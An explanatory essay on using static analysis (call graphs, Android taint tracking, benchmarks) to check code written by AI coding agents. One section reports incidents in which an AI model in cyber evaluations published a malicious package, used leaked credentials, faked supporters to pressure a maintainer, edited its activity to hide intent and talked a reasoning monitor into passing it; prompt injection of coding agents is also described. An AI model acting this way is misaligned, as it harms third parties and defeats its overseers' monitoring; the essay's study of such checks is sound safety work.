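# Static analysis as a check on code written by AI agents

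## What is static analysis, and why use it on code an AI agent wrote?

Static analysis is the examination of a program's code without running it. An analyser is a program that takes another program as input and reports what it could do when run, such as crash on an odd input or send a password off the machine. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) traces the technique to the early 1960s, when compilers began to use it to produce faster programs. Bug finders and code editors adopted it later. Web and mobile software then made it pressing to know how information flows through a program, including whether a secret can become public or a stranger's input can reach the file system unchecked.

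Those questions now come up for code that no person wrote. A coding agent is a language model that writes and changes code over many steps, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. Somebody has to decide whether the resulting code is safe to run. They can use static analysis, run the code under observation, read it themselves, or ask a language model to read it.

### Running the code, or getting somebody to read it

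Dynamic analysis means running a program and watching what it does. Kalhauge's *Introduction*, the opening notes of a university course on program analysis, points out that its great strength is proof, since an observer can see the program send the contact list to an unknown server. But the observer sees only the runs that somebody tried. Møller and Schwartzbach give a short C program full of memory errors, all in code that runs only when the user supplies exactly 42 arguments. Testers who never try 42 will find nothing wrong. A static analyser examines that code whether or not anybody ever runs it.

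A person reading code closely can also check parts that no test reaches, but this is slow. In *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025) marked by hand every harmful statement in 370 malicious packages from PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Each package took 75 to 120 minutes. At that pace, the full collection of 9,536 packages would have taken one person at least 1,488 working days, though just judging each package safe or malicious would presumably be faster. Harmful code made up 6,413 of 90,527 lines, or about 7%.

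An LLM reviewer, a language model asked to judge whether code is safe or malicious, is much faster than a person and can find things that people miss. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a 2026 briefing from a Washington think tank, describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic that reportedly found over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source code, including some that experts had missed for decades. A vulnerability is a flaw an attacker could exploit, usually introduced by mistake. The briefing also cautions that the model's judgements are probabilistic, so some findings will be wrong, and that whoever wrote the code can plant text in it that manipulates the reviewer.

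The simplest static analysis tools compare code with known vulnerability signatures, which is how CSIS describes conventional static analysis in general. The more capable tools in Møller and Schwartzbach's textbook work out what values a variable can hold at each point in a program, without needing signatures.

### What goes in and what comes out

A static analyser sometimes works on source code, the text a programmer writes. For Android apps, it more often works on bytecode, the compact instructions that a compiler produces from the source and that the phone executes. Every Android app includes its bytecode, so an outsider can analyse the app without the developer's cooperation.

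The app also contains a manifest, a file that lists its components and the permissions it requests. An Android app has no single starting point, so the analyser uses the manifest to help find where the operating system can start the app's code.

Last, the analyser needs rules that define what to look for. A rule might name the phone's contact list as a source, where sensitive data enters the analysis, and an outgoing network message as a sink, where data could escape. The analyser then maps which methods can call which others (a call graph) and, in many tools, follows the data from source to sink (taint tracking).

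A static analyzer produces a list of alarms. A useful alarm includes the rule and the place in the code, and for a data flow, the steps between the source and the destination. An alarm does not establish that anyone meant harm. A messaging app may upload the contact list to find the user's friends, and a spying app may upload it to sell. The data flow can be identical in both, so someone still has to judge whether the app has a legitimate reason to upload the list.

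### Precision, recall and soundness

Suppose 10 out of 100 apps steal data. An analyser flags 12 apps, and 8 of those 12 do steal data.

- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are right: 8 out of 12, or 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of real cases that raise an alarm: 8 out of 10, or 80%.

Four honest developers have some explaining to do, and two thieves got through.

Precision depends heavily on how rare data-stealing apps are. In a store with 10,000 apps, of which 10 steal data, the same analyser would still catch 8. But if it wrongly flags honest apps at the same rate as before (4 in 90), it would also raise about 444 false alarms, and precision would drop below 2%. Precision can therefore be much lower in an app store than on a test set with plenty of malware.

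An analysis is sound if it misses no behaviour of the kind it looks for. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. If 10 of 100 apps have the behaviour, an analyser that flags all 100 misses none of them, but its precision is 10%. Perfect recall on a test set does not establish soundness, because a sound analysis must miss nothing in any program that anyone could write.

The word "sound" often causes confusion because it has two meanings. Møller and Schwartzbach explain that a tool that verifies programs is usually called sound if it misses no errors, while an automated testing tool is called sound if every error it reports is real. Kalhauge mostly uses the second meaning but notes that people who build and use static bug finders tend to mean the first, which is the one that matters for finding malicious code.

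Few tools for real programming languages are sound in that sense. Møller and Schwartzbach write that modern analysers often sacrifice soundness for precision and speed, for instance when they handle reflection, where a program calls a method whose name it determines only while running.

### Why no analyser can be right every time

Static analysis is limited partly by mathematics. Under Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, if a property of program behaviour holds for some programs but not others, no algorithm can correctly decide whether it holds for every given program.

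The argument starts with a simpler question, whether a given program ever stops. Kalhauge assumes that a tool can always answer this correctly, then writes a program that runs the tool on its own code and does the opposite of the answer. The program loops forever if the tool answers that it stops, and stops if the tool answers that it never does. Either answer is wrong, so the tool cannot exist.

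No tool can perfectly detect contact-list theft. Suppose one could. For any program P that only does arithmetic, we could write a new program that runs P to the end and then sends the contact list to a stranger. The new program steals the contacts exactly when P stops, so the detector would also tell us whether P stops, which no tool can do for every P. Møller and Schwartzbach show that even if we consider only programs that are certain to stop, no analyser can always decide whether a program may fail.

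No analyser can give a correct answer about that new program for every P. If it always raises an alarm, the alarm will be false whenever P runs for ever. If it never raises one, it will miss a real theft whenever P stops. It can also return "maybe" or run out of time, leaving the decision to somebody else. Designers can choose which of these failures to accept.

Møller and Schwartzbach stress that useful answers are often possible for most realistic programs, and the theorem does not determine how often an analyser must fail. It also does not apply to questions about a program's text. It is easy to settle exactly whether a file contains a call to a particular function, though it may be harder to settle whether that call can ever run. One of the textbook's examples is a program that reads three whole numbers and checks whether their cubes add up to 42. Whether any input makes the check succeed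 was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, and finding the answer took over a million hours of computing.

Unlike an ordinary programmer, an attacker has a reason to write programs that analysers get wrong, so error rates measured on ordinary software probably understate the error rates on malicious code. Rice's theorem also applies to an LLM reviewer, because it is a program too.

### Four ways harm gets into an agent's code

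The agent may make **an honest mistake**, such as forgetting to check an input, and leave a vulnerability. Nobody meant harm or tried to hide anything.

Even if the agent's own code is fine, the agent may add a **malicious dependency**, a package that somebody else built to do damage. Ryan and colleagues cite the PyPI package soopsocks, which infected 2,653 Windows systems in 2025. In their sample, 86% of the harmful indicators were in the file that runs during installation, so the damage can be done before the agent's program runs. An analyser that checks only the agent's own code will not detect any of this.

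**An agent can be misled by text it reads.** A web page or a code comment can contain hidden instructions that manipulate the agent into writing or running something harmful. In this attack, known as prompt injection, the harmful intent comes from whoever planted the instructions. According to CSIS, research finds that such attacks on coding assistants often succeed, and that many existing defences stop less than half of the sophisticated ones.

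While pursuing its task, an agent can itself write a malicious payload (the part of a program that does deliberate harm), even when no outsider has planted anything. This happened on the open internet in 2026.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can hack before releasing them. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration.

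The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. It spent most of the session trying to get an account. After it published the package, 15 real systems installed it, and PyPI's own security systems removed it within about an hour. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic says it believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, who install new packages in isolated environments to see what they do. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials in the process, and the model used them to get into that vendor's live database. This is a hazard of dynamic analysis, because the scanner had to run the package to judge it.

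In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that the model had believed its surroundings were simulated. By September, the company thought it had relied too much on what the model said it believed. It then called the behaviour misaligned, citing biased reasoning, because the model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, because it kept pursuing the task when that could do harm.

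To check for biased reasoning, Anthropic showed the session's outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because the fresh copies saw each output without the preceding context. The evidence for recklessness seems stronger. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead hardly changed, at about 45%. The model stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

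Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

A second case involved the same model and does include concealment. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the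 code, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. AISI later replayed the session and warned the model of the risks just before it submitted the code. The model still submitted it, according to *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026).

### The appeal of a check that ignores explanations

In the British case, the agent tried to persuade a human reviewer and failed. After the PyPI incident, Anthropic tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught it. One type, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed it because it was persuaded by the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was getting hurt. Other learned checks did better, including a monitor that blocks actions as they happen, so the result isn't evidence against learned checks in general, but it is a reason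 to consider a check that ignores the author's reasoning.

A conventional static analyser checks a program by applying rules to its instructions. It does not take the agent's reasoning or messages to a maintainer as input. Comments in the code do not affect a data-flow calculation, and compiled Android bytecode does not contain them.

The rules are also fixed and written down by people, so anyone can read them and see what they cover, which nobody can do with the weights of a language model. (Whether the tools give the same output every time is a separate question.) Developers can also check the reasons for an alarm. If an analyser reports that an app sends the contact list to a server, a developer can follow the reported path from the line that reads the contacts to the line that sends them, and check each step against the code.

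## How does an analyser work out which code can run?

An analyser must work out which paths a program could take before it can trace data such as a contact list to a server. It maps the paths through each method and, separately, the calls between methods.

An analyser represents the possible paths through a single method as a control-flow graph. Each statement is a node, with an arrow to every statement that could run next. An ordinary assignment has one arrow out, an `if` has two, and a loop has an arrow back to its start. According to the lecture notes *Data-Flow Analysis* (2013), the program's inputs and the branches it will take are unknown during analysis, so the analysis has to allow for all of them. It therefore includes code that runs only when the user supplies exactly 42 arguments. The graph will also contain some paths that no real run could take, such as one that requires two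 contradictory conditions to be true.

The call graph has a node for each method and an arrow from each method to every method it can call. The analyser starts at an entry point, a method that the operating system or a framework calls to start part of the program, and follows the arrows. It treats whatever it reaches as code that can run and everything else as dead code. One missing arrow can therefore make the analyser mistake a large part of the program for dead code.

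### One call, several possible targets

Drawing the arrows is easy if each call names exactly one function, but calls often don't. Møller and Schwartzbach give a small program in which one function receives another as an argument and then calls it. Depending on the user's input, that call adds one to a number, subtracts one or returns the number unchanged. To draw the arrows, the analyser must know which functions could be passed as the argument, but that depends on which functions call which, and this is what the arrows are meant to show. Analysers usually work out both together, adding arrows until they find nothing new.

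Many Android apps are written in Java, which has the same difficulty with ordinary method calls. A class describes a kind of object, and a subclass can replace its parent's methods with its own versions. Which version runs depends on the object the method is called on when the program runs. In an example from Ryder (2003), class B is a subclass of A, and classes C and D are subclasses of B. Each of the four has its own version of a method called `foo`.

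The program's `main` method creates an A and a B, and passes the B to two other methods. The first receives it in a variable `a2`, declared as type A, and calls `a2.foo()`. The second assigns it to a variable `b3`, declared as type B, then assigns a new C to `b3` and calls `b3.foo()`.

Class hierarchy analysis uses only a variable's declared type. Since `a2` has type A, it could hold an A or an object of any subclass, so the analyser draws arrows to all four versions of `foo`. Points-to analysis follows objects from where the program creates them to where it uses them.

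| | Targets of `a2.foo()` | Targets of `b3.foo()` |
|---|---|---|
| Class hierarchy analysis | A, B, C, D | B, C, D |
| Points-to analysis | B | B, C |
| What actually runs | B | C |

The only object that reaches `a2` is the B that `main` created, so points-to analysis gets the first call exactly right. A basic version of the analysis ignores statement order, so for the second call it keeps both the B that came in and the C that replaced it. Neither call gets an arrow to D's `foo`, because the program never creates a D. If D's `foo` sent data to a server, class hierarchy analysis could cause a false alarm here that points-to analysis would avoid.

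But points-to analysis depends on tracing where each object comes from. If the program does create a D, but by a route the analyser cannot follow, such as reflection, the analyser has no record of it and omits the arrow to its `foo`. Class hierarchy analysis would keep the arrow because the class D exists. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) describes a real case of this. An analyser called OPAL has no model of a standard Java method that returns every member of a fixed set of values. OPAL therefore treated the set as empty and dropped every call that the program made on its members.

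Class hierarchy analysis does not guarantee a complete graph either. In *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (2026), Zhong, Wold and Windmann show a program of about a dozen lines that wraps a call in a lambda, an unnamed function that can be passed around like a value. Many Android analysers are built on a framework called Soot. By default, Soot's class hierarchy analysis does not connect the lambda to its code, so it marks the method called inside the lambda as unreachable, while a rival framework, WALA, finds that method.

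Knowing which algorithm a tool uses doesn't reliably tell you which calls it will find. In theory, a more precise method should only remove false arrows, but when Zhong and colleagues tested four frameworks on more than 125 Java programs, all four violated this rule. In one of them, SootUp, the more precise method found real calls through lambdas that class hierarchy analysis had missed.

### Android apps have no single beginning

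An ordinary Java program starts at a method called `main`, but an Android app has no such method. It consists of components, such as an activity (one screen of the app) or a service (a background task), and Android controls when they start, pause and stop by calling their lifecycle methods. Android also calls the app's callbacks, which are methods the app has registered to run on events such as a button press or a new GPS reading.

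Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues (2014), in *FlowDroid*, deal with this by writing the missing `main` themselves. FlowDroid is a taint tracker that generates an artificial main method for each app it analyses. Their example, a simplified version of real malware, reads a password from the screen when the app restarts and sends it by text message when the user presses a button. Its artificial main method looks roughly like this:

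```text
create the activity
onCreate
onStart
onResume
while p: sendMessage        (the button)
onPause
onStop
if p: onRestart, then back to onStart
onDestroy
```

Here `p` is a condition that FlowDroid cannot evaluate, so it has to follow both branches. One path through the method calls `onRestart`, which stores the password, and then `sendMessage`, which sends it. An analyser that did not model restarts would miss the theft.

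To find the callbacks, FlowDroid builds a call graph from each component's lifecycle methods and looks for places where the app registers a callback. A callback can register further callbacks, so FlowDroid adds the ones it finds to the graph and searches again until it finds no new ones. It also reads the app's layout files, since a button's callback may appear only there. In the artificial main method, components can run in any order, but a button's callback can run only while the button's screen is active.

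All this covers only the calls that somebody has set the tool up to recognise. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AsyncTask, an Android class for running work in the background. An app defines its own kind of AsyncTask, creates one and calls its `execute` method, the code for which is in Android, not in the app. Android then runs the app's `doInBackground` method and, when that finishes, its `onPostExecute` method, although no code in the app calls either one.

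This is an implicit call. It would be an ordinary chain of calls if the analyser also examined Android's own code, but most tools leave that out because it is too big. So somebody has to write a rule that `execute` leads to `doInBackground`, and another for every similar mechanism in Android and in each outside framework that apps use. Samhi and colleagues note that these mechanisms are not comprehensively documented.

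### How much do the tools miss?

To measure the gap, Samhi and colleagues compared the call graphs that analysers build with the methods that run on a phone. They started from 61 published tools that use a call graph. Of these, 21 had public source code and 14 would run. They dropped one that could analyse only 6 of 1,000 apps, and ran the remaining 13 in 25 configurations on 1,000 apps that a research archive collected in 2023.

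With a limit of one hour per app, the tools built a call graph for only 58% of apps on average. FlowDroid built graphs for 624 apps with class hierarchy analysis and 429 with SPARK, Soot's points-to analysis. A tool that ran out of time returned nothing, not even a partial graph. A longer limit would probably not have helped, since the tools had done just as well with ten minutes. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a tool as a gate, because they need a policy for the apps that get no answer, about two in five.

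For the other half of the comparison, the researchers added a logging statement to every method in each app. They then ran each app on an emulated phone for five minutes while a program called Monkey made random taps and swipes. If a method ran but was absent from a tool's call graph, the tool had made a mistake.

On average, the tools missed 61% of the methods that ran, and the best tool missed about 40%. These figures come from the 126 apps that every tool could analyse. Those apps were probably among the simplest, so results on the rest may well be worse.

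Five minutes of random tapping ran 8% of an app's methods on average, and the median was 4%. The number of methods that the tools missed is therefore a lower bound, since any method that ran is reachable and longer testing could only add to the list. The percentage missed could rise or fall with longer testing, because code deep inside an app might be easier or harder to find than code that runs in the first five minutes, and nobody knows which.

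The more precise algorithms missed more of the code that ran. In an average app, FlowDroid missed 1,294 of the methods that ran when it used class hierarchy analysis and 1,965 when it used SPARK. Leaving out libraries, the class hierarchy call graph contained 66% of the app's methods and the SPARK call graph only 12%. If SPARK were right, developers would be shipping about eight times as much code as their apps could ever use. Samhi and colleagues find this implausible and argue that researchers should fix the problem of missing code before refining precision further. They could not tell whether the problem lies in the precise algorithms themselves or only in these implementations.

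Some of the causes are simple. Seven of the 13 tools read only the first bytecode file in an app. SootFX recognised only threads as entry points and missed nearly everything. Three tools were extensions of FlowDroid, built to add missing calls to its graph, but they changed it very little. A published list of Android callbacks, which another team had extracted automatically, would have accounted for 379 of the 1,082,265 different methods that ran.

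Library methods are the largest group among the misses, probably because most of what runs in an app is library code. In the average app, 3,885 different methods ran, and only 1,355 of them were outside libraries. Among entry points, the tools missed library methods and the app's own methods at almost the same rate, about a third of each. The five methods that the tools missed most often all belong to an audio plugin for Flutter, a framework for building apps. Missed library methods are still a problem for anyone worried about malicious dependencies, since a dependency is a library.

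Samhi and colleagues attribute many of the missed methods to unrecognised entry points. Entry points made up 20% of the missed methods, and the other 80% ran as a result of some entry point. But the 80% figure doesn't show that unrecognised entry points caused those misses, because every method that runs is either an entry point or is reached from one. The tool could also have missed a method because it missed a call further down the chain. Better evidence comes from the cases they traced by hand, where the tool missed a callback from Flutter or Android and therefore missed the methods that ran as a result.

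The study tested only research tools with public source code, and commercial analysers may do better. The researchers wrote to the tools' developers, and five replied. None of the five was surprised, and they said that a complete call graph had never been their goal.

### Scylla, and calls that wait for a condition

Scylla is a family of Android malware that got into Google Play, the official app store. It runs its harmful code through JobScheduler, a part of Android that runs a piece of an app when chosen conditions are met. When Samhi and colleagues ran their 13 tools on Scylla, only 4 could reach the point that triggers the harmful code. Those 4 did not necessarily detect the malware, because a tool also needs a rule for recognising the code as harmful.

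In January 2026, the same researchers explained what their Scylla sample does (Samhi, Just and colleagues, *Resolving Conditional Implicit Calls to Improve Static and Dynamic Analysis in Android Apps*). The scheduled job keeps a background service alive, and the service checks whether the screen is off. If it is, the app opens a window of size zero, shows advertisements in it and generates fake clicks on them to earn money.

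Their tool, Archer, adds the missing arrows for calls of this kind. In their main example, an app creates a work request for a class named `MyWorker` and requires the phone to be charging and connected to a network. The app then passes the request to Android by calling `enqueue`. When both conditions hold, Android runs the `doWork` method of `MyWorker`. The app contains no call to `doWork` and no `if` statement.

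Points-to analysis can establish that the object passed to `enqueue` is a work request, but not which class to run, because the class name is inside the request. Archer therefore attaches the name `MyWorker` to the request when the app creates it, and tracks the name through each later step until it reaches `enqueue`. Archer then consults a table that the researchers compiled by hand from Android's code and documentation. The table lists 60 methods that can start such work and the 6 methods that Android may run in response. It pairs `enqueue` with `doWork`, so Archer draws an arrow from `enqueue` to the `doWork` method of `MyWorker`.

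If the analyser treated every `doWork` method as an entry point, it would also raise alarms about workers that the app never schedules, though the analysis would be simpler.

On 16 small test apps, 12 of which leak data, Archer found 11 of the leaks and FlowDroid found 2. Each raised one false alarm. The researchers wrote these apps themselves to test the calls that Archer handles, so its better result is unsurprising.

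Of 3,000 real apps that no antivirus engine flagged, 576 used a method that schedules code to run when a condition is met, as did 350 of 3,000 malicious apps. Using such a method is therefore not in itself suspicious. In these apps, Archer added about 3% more methods to the call graphs of the harmless ones and 4% to those of the malicious ones, and took roughly 20% longer. The researchers checked 100 of the new arrows by hand and found 88 correct.

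With the larger graphs, FlowDroid reported 68 more data leaks in the malicious apps and 177 more in the harmless ones. The researchers checked 50 of the 177 and confirmed 48. A "leak" here means only that data flowed from a listed source to a listed sink, which need not be theft. In 90 of the 177, the sink was the app's own settings store.

Archer also extracts the conditions, so a tester can meet them during dynamic analysis, for example by setting the emulated phone to charging and connecting it to a network. On seven of the test apps, 77% of the app's own code ran with this method, up from 60%. It also got Scylla to run its harmful code under observation. The researchers checked 100 conditions extracted from real apps and found that 96 were correct. In the other four, Archer had the right kind of condition but could not determine its value.

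These gains are useful, but 3% or 4% more methods is small compared with the 61% that the earlier study found missing. Archer closes only one of many gaps, and only for the mechanisms in its table.

### What happens to code outside the graph

Every later step of the analysis depends on the call graph. If a method is missing from the graph, a taint tracker will not follow data through that method, however good the tracker's rules are. The usual result is a missed theft, but Rafieian and colleagues point out that it can also be a false alarm, if the missing method is the one that checks the data and makes it safe.

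Soot, WALA and OPAL don't warn the user when they can't resolve a call, so the report on an app with a hidden payload can look the same as the report on a clean one.

Some security tools also use the call graph to dismiss alarms, on the reasoning that a flaw in unreachable code can do no harm. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested this approach by running two Python programs. Their analysis had judged 123 functions unreachable in asciinema, which records terminal sessions, but 113 of them ran. In Sublist3r, a search tool, 19 of 24 such functions ran. The analysis had also dismissed five security findings in asciinema as unreachable, but all five were in functions that ran.

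These error rates are not typical, since the researchers picked two programs in which the tool's call graph disagreed with one that people had drawn by hand. But they show that a few missing arrows can make many functions look unreachable. Asciinema chooses which command to run by looking up a class while it is running, and the tool could not trace this. Restoring four missing arrows made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

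When an analyser cannot work out which code will run, it can instead include everything that might. *A Hybrid Information Flow Analysis Framework for Android Hybrid Apps* (2026) takes this approach to apps that mix Java with JavaScript, the language of web pages. If the analysis cannot determine which script an app will run, it records a possible call to every Java method that any such script could call. It therefore misses less code, but presumably raises more false alarms.

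An analyser can also warn users where it may have missed calls. Rafieian and colleagues built CGRizz, which runs Java programs to find calls that the analysers Soot, WALA or OPAL missed, then uses a language model to trace each miss to a specific place in the analyser's code. CGRizz inserts a warning at that place. The researchers estimate that warnings learned from one set of programs would cover 74% to 92% of the missing calls in unseen programs, depending on the analyser.

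Programmers and coding agents can also avoid constructions that the analyser cannot follow. The researchers gave an agent 47 of CGRizz's reports and told it to rewrite the code so that the analyser could follow it, without changing what the program did. The agent succeeded in 30 cases, in one of which a single change restored 31 missing calls. In the other 17, the program relied on library functions that the agent could not safely replace, or its behaviour depended on things that can only be determined by running it.

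## How does taint tracking find stolen data, and how much does it miss?

A call graph shows which methods could run, but not what happens to the data inside them. A taint tracker follows data from source to sink by marking it as tainted where it enters, then working out which other variables could hold it.

A small program can steal the contact list by storing the contacts in a field (a named slot) of an object and passing that object to another method, which sends them.

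```text
     main:
1      box = new Parcel()
2      c = readContacts()        (source)
3      box.text = c
4      c = "finished"
5      upload(box)

     upload(p):
6      t = p.text
7      send(t)                   (sink)
```

The set of tainted values changes as follows:

| After line | Tainted values |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | `c` |
| 3 | `c`, `box.text` |
| 4 | `box.text` |
| 5, on entering `upload` | `p.text` |
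| 6 | `p.text`, `t` |
| 7 | alarm, because `t` has reached the sink |

Line 4 overwrites `c`, so `c` is clean again, but the copy in `box.text` is still tainted. At line 5 the analyser has to switch names, because `upload` uses the name `p` for the same parcel.

### What the five sensitivities are for

Analysers differ in what they can tell apart, and each such ability is called a sensitivity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues define five in *Analyzing Android Taint Analysis Tools*. For each sensitivity, the last column of this table gives a false alarm that an analyser without it could raise on a variation of the program above.

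| Sensitivity | What the analyser tells apart | False alarm without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | Earlier and later statements | The app sends `c` after line 4, when it holds only the word "finished" |
| Field | Different fields of one object | The parcel also has a title, and the app sends only the title |
| Context | Calls to one method from different places | A helper method trims spaces from the contacts in one place and from a greeting in another, and the app sends only the greeting |
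| Object | Objects created in different places | One parcel holds the contacts and another a greeting, and the app sends only the greeting |
| Path | Branches that no single run could combine | The app reads the contacts only in backup mode, and sends `c` only when not in backup mode |

FlowDroid has all of these except path sensitivity. *TaintBench* (Luo, Pauck and colleagues, 2022) compared the four most cited static taint trackers for Android and found that none was path-sensitive, partly because following every path separately takes too much computation.

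Every mistake in the table is a false alarm. An analyser that cannot distinguish two things has to treat both as tainted, so these abilities mainly improve precision and do little for recall. Most of the missed thefts described below have other causes.

### IFDS: looking for a route through a graph

Real programs have loops, branches and methods with hundreds of callers, so an analyser can't simply read the code from top to bottom, updating one set of tainted values. FlowDroid uses IFDS, a method that Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv published in 1995. IFDS turns the question "can this value be tainted here?" into "is there a route to this point in a graph?"

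The method starts with facts, such as "`c` is tainted". Each statement has a transfer function, a rule for working out which facts hold after the statement from those that held before it. *Highly Precise Taint Analysis for Android Applications* (Fritz, Arzt and colleagues, 2013), the original report on FlowDroid, gives the example of `x = y`, where if `y` was tainted before the statement, both `x` and `y` are tainted after it. A call to a source creates a new fact, and overwriting a variable removes one.

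The analyser then builds an expanded graph, with one node for each pair of a statement and a fact. It draws an arrow from one node to another when the transfer function leads from the first node's fact to the second's. In the example program, one route starts at line 2 with `c`, moves to `box.text` at line 3, passes through line 4 unchanged, becomes `p.text` inside `upload`, and reaches the sink as `t`. Another route follows `c` itself and stops at line 4. The analyser raises an alarm because at least one route reaches the sink.

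This works only if the analyser can follow each fact without checking which others hold. Taint usually meets this condition. After `z = x + y`, for instance, a tainted `x` or a tainted `y` is enough on its own to taint `z`. A rule such as "raise an alarm only if the app sends a name and a phone number together" would not meet the condition, because it depends on two facts at once.

A route that enters a method from one call must return to that same call, or the analyser would confuse the contacts with the greeting in the table's context example. IFDS therefore computes a summary of each method, such as "if the argument is tainted, so is the result", and reuses it at every call.

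In the worst case, the running time is proportional to *E* × *D*³, where *E* is the number of arrows in the program's ordinary control-flow graph and *D* is the number of possible facts. Doubling the number of facts can therefore make the analysis take eight times as long, while doubling the amount of code only about doubles the time. The number of facts must also be finite, but objects can contain other objects, so a program can build chains such as `x.f.g.h` of any length. FlowDroid follows these chains only up to a fixed length.

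### When one object has two names

A program can store data under one name and read it under another. Fritz and colleagues illustrate this with an example like the following, in which every `A` object contains another object called `g`.

```text
     main:
1      a = new A()
2      b = a.g
3      fill(a)
4      send(b.f)                 (sink)

     fill(z):
5      x = z.g
6      w = readContacts()        (source)
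7      x.f = w
```

The tracker follows the data forward from line 6 and marks `w` and then `x.f` as tainted. No later line mentions `x`, so a tracker that only went forward would stop there and miss the theft.

Fritz and colleagues solved this with a second search that runs backward. Whenever the program stores tainted data in a field, FlowDroid goes back through the code to find other names (aliases) for the same object. Starting from `x.f` at line 7, it finds at line 5 that `x` is another name for `z.g`, so `z.g.f` is tainted too. The caller passed `a` as `z`, so `z.g.f` is `a.g.f` in `main`. Line 2 shows that `b` is another name for `a.g`, so `b.f` is also tainted. FlowDroid then follows `b.f` forward from line 2 and reaches the sink at line 4.

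The researchers had also tried working out every alias in the program beforehand, but this was usually too slow and too imprecise. Zhang and colleagues found that the on-demand search fails when the program converts an object from one type to another, for instance when it receives a general screen element and then treats it as a button. FlowDroid then loses track of the data and misses the leak.

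### Good scores on small test apps

To test FlowDroid, its developers wrote DroidBench, a set of 39 tiny Android apps that each pose one or two problems for a taint tracker. FlowDroid found 26 of 28 leaks and raised 4 false alarms, which they report as 93% recall and 86% precision. Of the same leaks, the commercial products AppScan Source and Fortify SCA found 14 and 17, respectively.

The count of 28 leaks excludes 8 implicit flows, which FlowDroid was not designed to find. In an implicit flow, the program never copies the secret, but the secret determines what the program does. For example, an app could send "1" if a password begins with A and "0" if it does not. Including these 8 leaks lowers FlowDroid's recall to 72%.

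In *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?*, Pauck, Bodden and Wehrheim (2018) built a testing framework called ReproDroid and used it to test six Android taint trackers against the claims in the papers that introduced them. They scored accuracy by the F-measure, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. FlowDroid matched its published score on the version 2.0 subset of DroidBench that its own paper had used. It fell 9% short on the full set of DroidBench apps from before version 3.0, where the other tools they could compare fell short by 19% to 25%.

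By version 3.0, DroidBench had grown to 190 apps in 18 categories. FlowDroid scored a perfect 1.0 on fields and objects, but 0.1 on reflection and 0 on several categories, including native code (usually written in C) and code loaded while the app runs. It also scored 0 on implicit flows. By then it had an option to track them, but the researchers left it off because they were testing default settings.

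Some of the gaps have been partly fixed. FlowDroid originally followed data only within a single component. *I know what leaked in your pocket* (Li, Bartel and colleagues, 2014) introduced IccTA, an extension that rewrites the app so its components call each other directly, which lets FlowDroid follow data across them. In ReproDroid's test of flows between components, IccTA scored 0.71 and FlowDroid alone scored 0.35.

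Scoring a tool on real apps is much harder, because nobody has a list of all the leaks they contain. Pauck and colleagues ran their six tools on 30 large apps from Google Play and got 1,007 reports of possible leaks, only 26 of which came from more than one tool. They checked those 26 by hand and confirmed 22. FlowDroid had reported all 22 and none of the 4 false ones.

FlowDroid's seemingly perfect recall is overstated, because the list included only leaks that at least two tools had reported. Leaks that every tool missed could not count against it. FlowDroid also finished only 18 of the 30 apps within the half-hour limit.

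### TaintBench: 39 pieces of real malware

TaintBench avoids most of this circularity because people looked for the thefts before any tool did. Luo and colleagues started with Contagio, a public collection of 344 malicious Android apps. They kept the 58 that came with a description of what the malware does, then dropped 16 whose obfuscated code was too hard to read. Two researchers searched each remaining app for harmful flows together at one computer, and a third checked their findings. They found 149 flows in 39 apps.

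The researchers had originally planned to run the tools first and check the results, but three tools reported 21,623 flows, far too many to check. The tools also missed some of the main thefts, such as leaks of banking information. After the manual search, the researchers ran FlowDroid and another tracker, Amandroid, and checked the flows these added. They found 54 more real flows, which brought the total to 203, and 46 false ones. ReproDroid could score only 186 of the 203 because it could not distinguish between two flows in the other cases.

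The researchers tried four ways of choosing the lists of sources and sinks. The table gives the number of flows found out of 186.

| Sources and sinks | FlowDroid, April 2017 | FlowDroid, January 2019 | Amandroid, November 2017 | Amandroid, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's default list | 26 (14%) | 16 (9%) | 2 (1%) | 5 (3%) |
| Fitted to the whole suite | 84 (45%) | 41 (22%) | 31 (17%) | 6 (3%) |
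| Fitted to each app | 102 (55%) | 43 (23%) | 31 (17%) | 6 (3%) |
| Fitted to each single flow | 101 (54%) | 42 (23%) | 31 (17%) | 6 (3%) |

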